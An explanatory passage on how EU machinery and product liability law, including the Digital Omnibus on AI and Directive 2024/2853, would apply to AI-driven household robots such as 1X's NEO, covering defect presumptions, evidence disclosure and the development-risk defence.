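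In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, whose consolidated text dated 29 May predates the change. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the requirements for high-risk AI in machines, such as a vision system that detects people, will move from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements, and EUROGIP notes that their practical effect will depend on the details. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

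If a defective product causes damage, the revised Product Liability Directive holds the manufacturer liable regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, the Directive now covers AI and other software, psychological harm, and property damage of any amount, so an owner could claim for £60 worth of broken glasses. The Directive sets no standard for how well a robot must see, and missing one object doesn't prove that the robot was defective.

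A household would find it very hard to prove a defect in a learned system. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that courts can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. It is uncertain whether an injured owner could get that record through a court.

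Manufacturers may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product came out. Countries can limit this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence would be weak if a robot drove into a glass door, since researchers have known for years that depth sensors can miss glass.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt *Directive 2024/2853* into national law, according to EU Monitor. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to a robot released that November. If NEO reaches EU buyers in 2027 or later, as 1X's plans imply, the new rules will apply to it. Buyers in Great Britain must rely on separate British law.
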